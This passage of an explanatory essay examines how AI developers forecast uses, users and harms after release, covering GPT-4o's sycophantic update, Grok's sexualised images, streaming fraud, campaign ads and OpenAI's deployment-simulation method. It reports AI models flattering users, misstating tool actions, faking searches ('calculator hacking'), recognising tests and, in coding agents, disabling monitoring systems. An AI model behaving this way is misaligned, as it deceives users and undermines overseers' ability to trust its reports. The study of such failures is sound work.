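The coders agreed only moderately on the type of failure, and Jiao and colleagues call these findings provisional. But the coders had the most trouble with distinctions within the broad groups, such as malicious versus merely improper use, so the broad totals are probably more reliable than the finer counts.

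A benchmark that scores one reply at a time would miss many of these failures. A teenager can become dependent on a companion chatbot over several weeks without any reply breaking a rule. At one American school, a weapons detector made an ordinary error and mistook a pupil's bag of crisps for a gun. Armed police then handcuffed the pupil because no one was required to check the alarm first. A test of the detector's accuracy would not have covered the school's procedure.

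Other victims never use the system. When pupils use an app to make fake nude pictures of their classmates, the girls in the pictures are affected non-users. An age limit on the app does not protect them from pictures made by adults. Sexualisation and sexual exploitation accounted for 447 incidents, a third of the total.

The study's evidence does not fully support its title. Jiao and colleagues did not check whether the systems had passed any benchmark, so they can show only that common tests do not fit the reported harms well. Some developers also test more than single replies. Anthropic, for instance, simulates longer conversations about self-harm, though these are still much shorter than a friendship of several months.

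Sexual images may also rank so high partly because they lead to police investigations and headlines. Jiao and colleagues warn that dependency develops in private and rarely produces an event that anyone reports.

In many of the reported cases, though, someone could easily have predicted before release that children would be affected. A company that adds a chatbot to an app popular with teenagers can expect teenagers to use it, and a school that installs a weapons detector knows it will scan students. A developer that asked only who its users would be would have had more trouble identifying the classmates in the fake pictures.

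## Uses and users that appeared after release

Incident reports cover uses that went wrong. To learn what most people do with a model, researchers need records of ordinary use, which the developers hold. OpenAI and Anthropic now regularly publish statistics from their records.

### Who uses the models, and for what

The first large study of ChatGPT was *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by OpenAI staff and academic economists. The study sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. A language model sorted the messages by topic and purpose, so no person had to read them.

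The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53 percent in June 2024 to 73 percent a year later. Daily work messages more than tripled in that time, from 213 million to 716 million, but other messages grew eightfold. Practical guidance, writing and searches for information made up nearly 80 percent of messages, and programming only 4.2 percent. David Deming, one of the economists who studied the messages, said in Harvard's *ChatGPT usage appears ‘more wholesome and practical’ than researchers expected* (2025) that he had expected less innocent uses.

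The shift away from work came mostly from existing users changing what they did with ChatGPT, rather than from new users. Chatterji and colleagues also found that people who had signed up earlier kept sending more messages, which they attribute to better models and to users slowly discovering new uses for existing abilities. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that users had tried twice as many kinds of task six months after signing up as in their first weeks. That count is cumulative, so it could only rise, but the doubling still fits the view that people learn what a technology is for by using it.

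Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) have since extended the series in *OpenAI Signals v3.0*, which covers a million messages a month up to September 2026. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) examines all 24 Signals files, and Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* examines the figures on searches for information.

| Share of ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
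|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Seeking information | 16.7% | 20.2% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Related to work (any topic) | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| From users with typically feminine first names | 42.2% | 51.8% |
| From users aged 18 to 24 | 39.3% | 30.6% |
| From users aged 65 and over | 0.9% | 2.7% |

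OpenAI could have predicted some of this, because it followed from its own decisions. Requests for images jumped in April 2025, when ChatGPT gained a better image generator, and rose again after another such release a year later. Programming probably fell because programmers moved to specialised tools, including OpenAI's Codex, which the data exclude. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that media accounts for more than one message in ten in Brazil and Colombia, which would have been harder to predict.

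ChatGPT's users also changed. About 80 percent of active users had typically masculine names in the first months after its launch in November 2022, compared with 48 percent by June 2025. If OpenAI had recruited testers who resembled its first users, they would not have been representative of its users in 2025.

Claude's users differ from ChatGPT's. In the March edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found that computing and mathematical tasks made up 35 percent of conversations on Claude.ai. Claude and ChatGPT can both write code and suggest a recipe, so testing the models alone would not have revealed this difference.

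Claude's uses can also shift quickly. Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal use of Claude.ai rose from 35 to 42 percent of conversations, while coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent. Anthropic attributes some of the fall to students' winter holidays and some of the rise to an influx of casual users. Each figure came from a single week.

For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations continuously and found that personal use rose from about 35 percent on weekdays to just under 50 percent at weekends. Requests for recipes peaked around 6 p.m. and requests for sleep advice around 5 a.m. The maker of an AI homework tutor could use such data to notice that pupils were talking to it late at night, but only after they had started.

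### Whom the figures leave out

Both OpenAI datasets leave out people who say they are under 18, have deleted their accounts or refused to let OpenAI train on their messages. The 2025 study also leaves out banned users, deleted conversations and anyone who had not logged in. Neither dataset includes OpenAI's business and university plans, so both understate use at work and in education, as OpenAI acknowledges in *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026).

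Gaps in the usage records make it harder to check forecasts of harm. The records exclude teenagers, except those who lied about their age, and accounts that OpenAI banned, which presumably include many of the fraudsters and abusers that red teams worry about. People may also be more likely to delete conversations about private matters. The records also don't cover people who are affected by AI without using it, such as rejected job applicants.

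Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 Claude users and linked their answers to how they used it. Only 12 percent were women, and roughly 30 percent had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 percent of American workers. The company left out people with fewer than five sessions, so the survey cannot show why some people try Claude a few times and stop.

Even for the users these studies include, measurements of use disagree. In the 2025 study, searches for information grew from 14 to 24 percent of ChatGPT use in a year. *Signals* classified messages with the same written instructions, but found growth from only 16.7 to 18.3 percent over almost the same period. Search Engine Journal points to differences in sampling and averaging, but OpenAI has not explained the gap. Since two measurements of past use can differ by more than five percentage points, it is hard to fault a forecast for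 missing by as much.

### Personal advice and companionship

OpenAI identified emotional reliance on its models early. Its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes testers using language that suggested a bond with the model, such as a remark about their last day together. OpenAI thought that friendships with an AI might help lonely people but could also reduce their need for human company. It did not estimate how many people would form such bonds, and it responded by planning further study.

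The card came out in August 2024, as OpenAI was extending GPT-4o's voice mode. The public had been using the text version since May, so the warning was already late for text.

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published research on emotional use of ChatGPT, including a four-week experiment with almost a thousand people. They found that emotional engagement was rare overall and concentrated among a small number of heavy users.

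A month later OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged their anger. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to reward agreeable answers. Some expert testers had said before release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy. It released the update because the standard test results looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it.

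In this case, testing with real users led OpenAI to a worse decision. The trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people like flattery. Some testers had doubts but no data to support them, and OpenAI gave more weight to the data it had.

OpenAI also admitted to misjudging how often people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It wrote that people had begun to use it this way, "something we didn't see as much even a year ago". The company had known of this use but had not kept up with its growth.

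Estimates of how often people discuss personal matters with ChatGPT depend on what is counted. Chatterji and colleagues (2025) put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9 percent of messages, a share they called fairly small, though it amounted to about 50 million messages a day. Infobae's *Uno de cada siete chats de ChatGPT pide consejos de vida* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI document that an employee gave to the *New York Times*. The document put requests for life advice at about 15 percent of conversations, almost half of them about conflicts with other people. Life advice is a broader category, and the 2025 study would count some of it as practical guidance.

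Surveys produce higher numbers because they count people rather than messages. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that 33 percent of 2,028 British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, though only 4 percent did so daily. Such a figure is compatible with a low share of messages. If everyone wrote equally often, and a third of users sought support in one message out of twenty while the rest never did, such messages would make up 1.7 percent of the total.

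*Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) analysed a survey of 467 British and American adults who use AI socially. About 75 percent named a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT as their companion, and 20 percent named a dedicated app. A regulator that examined only products sold as companions would have missed the products that most respondents used.

These users also don't all want the same thing. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of posts on Reddit's ChatGPT forum, found that people who wrote about therapy used words such as "help" and "health", while those who wrote about companionship were more likely to mention the model's personality. Someone who wants a substitute therapist may welcome a model that contradicts them, but someone attached to a model's personality may mind any change to it.

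The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched* recounts that OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, then reversed the decision after some users protested that they had formed valuable relationships with the old one. OpenAI had written about emotional bonds a year earlier, so it could have expected that removing the model would distress some users. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by its own count only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, though that was hundreds of thousands of people.

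Both companies have since taken steps to improve the advice their models give. Anthropic examined a million Claude conversations and found that about 6 percent sought personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of these, and in 25 percent of those about relationships, according to Главком's *Штучний інтелект втрутився в особисте життя мільйонів*. Anthropic then adjusted its training, and in its internal tests the next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about relationships half as often. In September 2026, more than two years after the public began using GPT-4o, OpenAI introduced a test called MentalHealthBench. Ámbito's *Cerca del 15 % de los chats de ChatGPT piden consejos* reports that more than 80 psychologists and psychiatrists in 22 countries helped with the test, which checks, among other things, whether the model asks for enough information before it gives advice.

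### Sexualised images made with Grok

Anyone could have predicted that people would use an image generator to undress women. An app called DeepNude had offered this in 2019. In January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread widely on the social network X, where people use Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

xAI had named the use itself, since its rules forbade pornographic depictions of real people. But in August 2025 it gave Grok's image and video generator a "spicy" mode, and a reporter for The Verge soon obtained a topless video of Swift without having asked for nudity. In late December 2025 X made it easy to edit other people's pictures with Grok. Users began replying to women's photographs with requests to put them in bikinis or less, and Grok posted the results in public.

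The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated in January 2026 that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and defined sexualised images to include people in underwear and swimwear as well as nudity. The total would still be very large under a much stricter definition.

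xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers. In mid-January, with regulators in several countries investigating and Indonesia and Malaysia blocking Grok, it announced that it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing. Reporters still found ways around the new limits. But xAI announced them within about three weeks of the images' spread, which suggests that it could have tried something similar before release. OpenAI had been more cautious in 2022, when it at first barred users of its DALL-E 2 image generator from uploading realistic faces.

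The women in the pictures were affected by Grok without using it, and some had only posted a holiday photograph. xAI's rule against such images covered them, at least on paper, so the company's failure was to release a tool that made the rule easy to break.

### Generated music and streaming fraud

Most streaming services pay musicians from a shared pool, according to their share of plays, so anyone who can fake plays can take money from everyone else. A fraudster who uses bots to play one song a million times a day is likely to attract attention, but he can avoid it by spreading the plays over thousands of songs, which a music generator supplies cheaply.

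American prosecutors described such a scheme in September 2024, when they charged Michael Smith, a musician in North Carolina. According to the indictment, he at one point had 1,040 bot accounts, each able to play about 636 songs a day. At half a cent per play, those 661,440 daily plays would earn about $3,300 a day, or $1.2 million a year. The prosecutors also quoted a 2018 message in which he told his partners that they needed a lot of songs quickly to get around the services' anti-fraud rules.

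The streaming company Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks attract only 1 to 3 percent of streams, and in 2025 up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent.

Evaluating the music would not have revealed these users, because they hardly care whether the songs are good. Google researchers described MusicLM, an early music generator, in January 2023 and held it back at first. They discussed cultural bias, and the harm to musicians they had in mind was that the model would copy existing music.

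The scheme has been public knowledge since Smith's indictment, so any company that sells a music generator could know about it. Deezer has responded by labelling generated tracks, keeping them out of its recommendations and withholding royalties for plays it identifies as fraudulent. It has a strong reason to act because its own payments are at stake. A company that sells a music generator is paid for subscriptions whether the customer is a hobbyist or a fraudster, and the musicians who lose money are not its customers.

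### Campaign advertising

Campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the US midterm elections of November 2026, according to a count Nieman Lab cites in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). This was more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, which implies that they spent less than about $62,000 that year. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party paid for about 90 percent of the advertisements.

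Developers had named political use well before this. In January 2024 OpenAI said it would not let people build applications for political campaigning with its tools until it knew more about how persuasive the tools were. It also set its image generator to decline requests for pictures of real people, including candidates. By the company's count, ChatGPT turned down more than 250,000 requests for images of the leading American politicians in the month before that year's presidential election. OpenAI did not, however, publish a forecast of how much campaigns would spend.

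The main users had also shown their interest publicly. In April 2023 the Republican National Committee released an advertisement with AI-generated images of an imagined second term for President Biden. A forecaster could reasonably have expected party organisations to do more of this, but the timing was harder to predict. Many experts expected AI-made content to flood elections in 2024, but spending on these advertisements was tiny that year and had become enormous two years later.

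The spending total includes very different uses. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Fortune, 2026) describes clips that replaced stock footage as well as deepfakes, including a fabricated monologue by a candidate for the Senate in Texas. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI by October 11, and more than 70 percent of them did not disclose it. An undisclosed picture of a wheat field does little harm, but a voter who believes the monologue has been deceived about what a candidate said. The total does not separate harmless uses from deceptive ones or show whether any ad changed a vote.

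OpenAI's 2024 restrictions also applied only to its own products. By 2026 campaigns could choose among many video generators, including open-weight ones. A developer that foresees a harmful use and restricts it does little to protect voters if campaigns can use another company's model.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because its ability to hack had increased sharply. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software. In this case the developer identified the users it feared (attackers) and the use (breaking into systems), and restricted the release because of them.

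Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell how much better the model was at finding them in practice. If other developers kept to the trend, the restriction would have given defenders roughly seven months before one of them produced a comparable model. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

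Nobody can count the attacks that the restriction prevented, so it is hard to say how well it worked. It also kept organisations outside the programme from using the model to check their own software. But it looks like a sensible decision under uncertainty, because a wrongly delayed release loses some months of use, whereas Anthropic could not undo a successful attack on a hospital.

### Failures of foresight and failures of weight

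| Case | Named in advance | Frequency forecast | Acted on in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and companionship | Yes, but after the text release | Not in the system card | Further study planned |
| Sexualised images (Grok) | Yes, in xAI's own rules | No public forecast | A written ban that was easy to break |
| Streaming fraud | Publicly by 2024; the MusicLM paper named copying | No public forecast | By Deezer more clearly than by makers of generators |
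| Campaign advertising | Yes | Not in OpenAI's plans for 2024 | By OpenAI, for its own tools |
| Hacking (Mythos Preview) | Yes | Not needed for the decision | Yes, with restricted access |

Grok is the clearest case of a company giving too little weight to a use it knew about. xAI had seen its own product produce an example and made the pictures easier to create anyway. The sycophantic update was mostly the same kind of failure, because OpenAI overruled a warning from its testers. But it was also partly a failure of foresight, because the company had underestimated how many people were asking ChatGPT for personal advice.

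Researchers, at least those thinking about copying, initially failed to foresee streaming fraud. Overlooking it after September 2024 is harder to excuse as a lack of foresight. People did foresee the use of AI in campaign advertising but were wrong about when it would become common. It is less clear that this was a failure, since much of the spending may have gone on harmless footage.

Anthropic had some advantages in the Mythos case that the other developers lacked. Its staff could measure the dangerous ability without any users and, as with biological weapons, did not need to know how many attackers there were. OpenAI could not have measured attachment to GPT-4o so quickly. The likely victims of Mythos also included banks and governments, which can put pressure on Anthropic. The women whom Grok's users digitally undressed had much less influence over xAI.

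The five cases in the table can't be used to calculate a success rate. Four are well known because something surprising or harmful happened, and the fifth is included for contrast. A developer that correctly anticipated 996 uses out of 1,000 would still have missed four. Hindsight also makes the early warnings look more pointed than they did among dozens of others in a system card. As with Pool's telephone forecasts, calculating a rate would require a list fixed in advance that included ordinary uses. Requests for tutoring or teaching made up about a tenth of ChatGPT messages in the 2025 study, but a developer's correct prediction that students would ask for homework help would be unlikely to make the news.

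## Forecasting behaviour from earlier users' conversations

OpenAI now makes checkable forecasts of how often its own models misbehave. It lists the kinds of misbehaviour in advance, predicts a rate for each and compares the predictions with what happens. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, deployment simulation, which reruns earlier users' conversations with an unreleased model. Unlike red teaming, it doesn't require anyone to imagine what people will ask.

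### How the simulation works

Call the model that people use now Y, and the model awaiting release X. The procedure has five steps:

1. OpenAI picks users' messages at random from recent conversations with Y. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and deletes everything after it.
2. X writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
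4. Staff add any important discoveries to the list and fix the instructions that another language model will use to grade the replies. The grader then measures how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs, and these rates are the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader goes through real conversations with X, and OpenAI compares the results with the forecast.

OpenAI forecasts how often a new model X will misbehave after release by having it answer messages that people sent to an earlier model Y. For a kind of misbehaviour *c*, r_c(X→Y) is the rate at which it occurs in those answers, and r_c(X) is the realised rate once X has its own users.

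Suppose a company plans to replace the model behind its homework tutor. Its records include late-night conversations with lonely pupils that nobody at the company has noticed. A random sample would probably contain some of these, and the audit might show that the new model answers them badly. The company could then fix the problem even though nobody had identified the group or the use beforehand.

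A rerun like this might also have detected the sycophancy in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, because the flattery appeared in replies to ordinary messages. But the audit's definition of misbehaviour would have had to include flattery.

Real conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from real use or an evaluation. It labelled 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with about 99 percent or more for every set of conventional tests.

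### How accurate the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of emotional dependence, and most of the others concerned dishonesty, such as the model claiming to have finished work it had not done.

For nine kinds of harmful content, Williams and colleagues could compare the simulation with an older OpenAI test made up of difficult messages that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Over three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, and the older test did so in 7.

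Extremism accounts for three cases of the simulation's five-case lead over the older test. The older test recorded no extremist replies from any of the models, so it never predicted a change in extremism. Without extremism, the simulation was still more accurate, with 9 of 10 cases right compared with 7 for the older test, but this is a small sample.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of misbehaviour rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The forecasts also correlated strongly with the outcomes, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others.

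A stricter test compares the simulation with the assumption that each rate will stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score over all 20 was no better. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer does not know beforehand which rates will change that much, so it cannot use the simulation for those and the previous model's rates for the rest.

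| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating what a tool did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

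The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues concede that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method. But they found that an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed this behaviour before it first appeared in GPT-5.1. It was the only new kind of misbehaviour they knew of in these releases, and one case is weak evidence of how many others an audit would catch.

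The error on emotional reliance matters more for anyone worried about lonely users. OpenAI would have expected GPT-5.4 to encourage unhealthy attachment about as often as its predecessor, but it did so two and a half times as often. Even an accurate forecast would have covered only the model's replies, because the grader does not measure how many people become dependent.

The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered the forecasts shown in the table on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Hindsight therefore did not shape these later forecasts, but OpenAI could not have used them to decide on the release. The original forecasts did not beat the no-change assumption overall.

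OpenAI says it has used the method to find blind spots in its other tests and to inform safeguards and release decisions. It does not name any release that it changed or delayed as a result.

### Errors from the environment and from changed conversations

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real product or because people's conversations have changed. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on messages that people had sent to GPT-5.4 itself. Any difference from its real rate of misbehaviour had to come from the simulated environment. They then compared this rerun with GPT-5.4's replies to messages from the GPT-5.2 period. Both used the same model and environment, so the difference came from the conversations.

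The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was a mismatch, since fixed, between the software that ran the simulation and the software behind the real product.

This is encouraging, since engineers can improve a test environment more easily than they can predict users. But the conversations had little time to change. Both samples came from ChatGPT, the GPT-5.2 sample from December and January and the GPT-5.4 sample from March. The small error from changed conversations therefore shows that ChatGPT's users were fairly stable over a few months, at least in ways that affected these 20 rates.

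Misbehaviour rates varied from week to week even while the same model was in use. The typical weekly variation was larger than the typical change from one model to the next, although OpenAI also altered system prompts and other settings during those weeks. Sampling only the most recent conversations might reduce the forecasting error.

### What happens when a new group arrives

Deployment simulation runs a new model on messages that users sent to an earlier one. Those users had already chosen the earlier model and were writing to a model with its abilities. The sample includes nobody who came because of the new model. The method therefore cannot forecast changes in who uses a model or for what, although OpenAI suggests that it could forecast any property of a deployment. If programmers sent 5 percent of the messages to the earlier model, about 5 percent of the messages in the simulation will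 come from programmers too.

A small new group can make a large difference. Suppose that X attracts people who send 2 percent of all messages, and that they meet a certain failure in 500 of every 100,000 replies. Everyone else meets it in 5 of every 100,000. The true rate per 100,000 is then:

0.02 × 500 + 0.98 × 5 = 10 + 4.9 = 14.9

The earlier conversations include none from the new group, so the forecast failure rate is 5. The true rate is about three times as high because the new group, which sends one message in fifty, encounters two thirds of the failures.

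After release, the developer would see a higher rate than expected. It could rerun X on the messages X had received, find a rate close to 14.9 again and conclude that the conversations had changed. It would still have to find out who the new users were.

The old records might already contain a few of these people. If they sent 0.2 percent of the messages to Y, the forecast would rise only to about 6 per 100,000. In a sample of 200,000 replies, the grader would find about 12 failures, of which 2 came from the group, too few for anyone to notice a pattern. A developer could sample more conversations from the group, but only if someone had already identified it and the developer suspected a problem.

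An accurate average can also hide differences between users. If the same people had always sent 2 percent of the messages, the forecast would correctly be 14.9, but that figure would not show that a few users met the failure a hundred times as often as everyone else. Williams and colleagues report rates by kind of misbehaviour, not by kind of user.

The study also leaves out some existing users. It excludes ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding tool Codex, OpenAI's own employees and the API, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models. It also excludes temporary chats, conversations with attached files and people who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample would miss a homework tutor built on the API, or a patient who uploads a blood test and asks what it means. OpenAI's published statistics on how people use ChatGPT have some of the same gaps.

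Williams and colleagues also warn that their results are not evidence that the forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden, large change in what a model can do. For example, requests for images jumped when ChatGPT gained a better image generator in late March 2025. A simulation based on conversations from February would have included too few such requests, however well it reproduced the new model.

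OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has less than a 10 percent chance of containing an example. OpenAI therefore continues to use red teaming and other targeted tests for such failures.

### Forecasts from public conversations

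Only a developer has recent records of its users' conversations. To find out whether outsiders could use the method, Williams and colleagues tried it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Contributors to WildChat got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to the publication of their anonymised chats.

Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecasts from 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent records. In 64 percent of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts were right about which would misbehave less, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

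These results are surprisingly good, given that the conversations were two to three years old and came from people who knew that strangers might read them. They suggest that many failures in ordinary chat depend only weakly on who is asking.

WildChat was much less useful for newer kinds of work. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examined six kinds of misbehaviour related to agents, which use tools and carry out tasks over many steps. The forecasting errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 percent consisted of a single greeting.

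WildChat therefore gives some idea of how well forecasts hold up when people's uses change. Its forecasts were fairly accurate for uses people already had for chatbots in 2023, but poor for those that became common later. However, part of the error may come from the difficulty of reproducing the tools, and WildChat did reveal calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the right rate.

Public conversations also let researchers compare rival companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat messages through 15 models from four developers. An OpenAI model judged the replies, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have favoured other OpenAI models.

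### Simulating agents that use tools

A coding agent may take hundreds of actions, such as editing files or contacting other systems, to complete one request. An evaluator cannot safely let an unreleased model repeat these actions on live systems, because the test could cause the harm it was meant to predict. OpenAI therefore uses a second language model to simulate the tools' responses.

Williams and colleagues tested simulated continuations using about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. They showed a language model judge a real continuation and a simulated one, and asked it which was real. At first, it chose the simulated one only 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, almost the 50 percent expected from guessing, once the model simulating the tools could consult the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and a database of past tool responses.

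OpenAI used the method before releasing GPT-6 Astra, rerunning 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra and with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system.

The card treats this mainly as evidence about use inside OpenAI, because outside customers give the model different tasks. It also reports that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6 percent of the simulated runs, compared with 0.76 percent in the original traffic, which came from several models. Simulations based on real conversations may no longer pass for real use as well as they did with GPT-5.2.

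### Language models in the role of users

Deployment simulation stops after one reply, so it cannot show how a user would respond to the new model. To test a whole conversation, evaluators often have another language model play the user. Anthropic does this in its tests on self-harm, and OpenAI did it for Astra in tests on mental health and emotional reliance. Such tests reveal less about real use when the simulated users behave less like people.

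For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a study at Carnegie Mellon University in which 451 people and 31 language models played the same airline and retail customers in 165 tasks. The same AI agent served them all. It completed 63.6 percent of the tasks with people and a higher share with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8 percent.

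The simulated customers made the agent's job easier. They volunteered details such as order numbers and seldom complained when something went wrong. Only 1 percent of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29 percent of people's, and 49 percent were polite, compared with 15 percent of people's. Hindustan Times' *When AI plays the customer* describes a participant who typed only a name and postcode when asked for them. GPT-4o answered the same question in a full sentence and finished the task in three turns instead of eight.

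Using a more capable model did not reliably help. In a small trial, Zhou and colleagues rewrote a simulator's instructions to reflect what they had learned about people, and its overall resemblance score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Their comparison may understate the gap between simulated and real users, because the participants were also playing a part, and someone pretending to have missed a flight has less reason to lose patience than someone who really has.

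Simulated users also represent some groups better than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the same retail tasks. An agent succeeded in 50.6 percent of attempts with American speakers of Standard American English and in 39.4 percent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated results differed from the real ones by an average of 11.7 percentage points for the Standard American English speakers and 20.3 points for the African American Vernacular English speakers.

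Chance may explain some of the error for both groups, because the researchers sorted the tasks by difficulty using only five simulated attempts at each. Chance is less likely to explain the difference between the groups, because both drew on the same set of tasks. A company that tested its agent only with simulated customers would have seen no sign that the agent served one group worse.

Both studies gave people a goal, but real customers can also lose interest. Chen (2026) studied this in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, using 2,790 conversations between real customers and a Chinese matchmaking service's AI sales agent. The customers were parents looking for partners for their adult children, and 793 of them paid. Chen took a sample of the conversations, had a language model write the customer's next message at several points in each, and compared it with the customer's actual message.

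Among people who never bought, 25.1 percent of real messages showed resistance, such as saying they were busy, compared with 13.5 percent of simulated ones. After a sales pitch, 45.3 percent of real customers' messages showed interest in buying, compared with 75.2 percent of simulated messages. A company that trained its agent against these simulated customers would overestimate how well a pitch works.

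Chen then told the simulator that it could be bored, curt or impatient. This removed most of its overall eagerness, but it was still slightly too keen in conversations with people who did not buy and had become too reluctant in those with people who did. Chen concludes that the simulator had learned to act uninterested but had not learned which people should be uninterested.

That standard seems too strict. Suppose two customers have had identical conversations so far. One now says he is busy and leaves, while the other asks the price and buys. Even a perfect simulator, given only the shared history, would produce each reply half the time. On average, its replies would seem too keen compared with the first customer's and too reluctant compared with the second's. So the gap that remained after the new instructions is weak evidence against simulated users. The response to the pitch is better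 evidence, because that comparison did not sort customers by what they did later.

The same eagerness could distort a test of the homework tutor. After a clumsy reply, a real lonely pupil might close the app, but a simulated one might keep talking and give the tutor another chance to suggest an adult who could help.

An article in the Hindustan Times proposes checking simulated users against real records from the same product before relying on them, with separate results for each language and for people who gave up. The article reports finding no published comparison of this kind for any Indian language. The check would show whether a simulator behaves like a company's existing customers, but not who else will use the product, because a simulator plays whatever user it is given, whether a person or another language model wrote the description. For a company launching its first tutor, which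 has no records to check against, the article recommends a small trial with real users.

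## Imagining uses and affected people before release

A developer can learn little about who else will use its model from simulated users or old conversations. Researchers have built several tools to help assessors think of uses, affected people and harms. Other researchers ask people to write stories about the future, or observe them in a mock-up of it.

### Starting from a product or a technology

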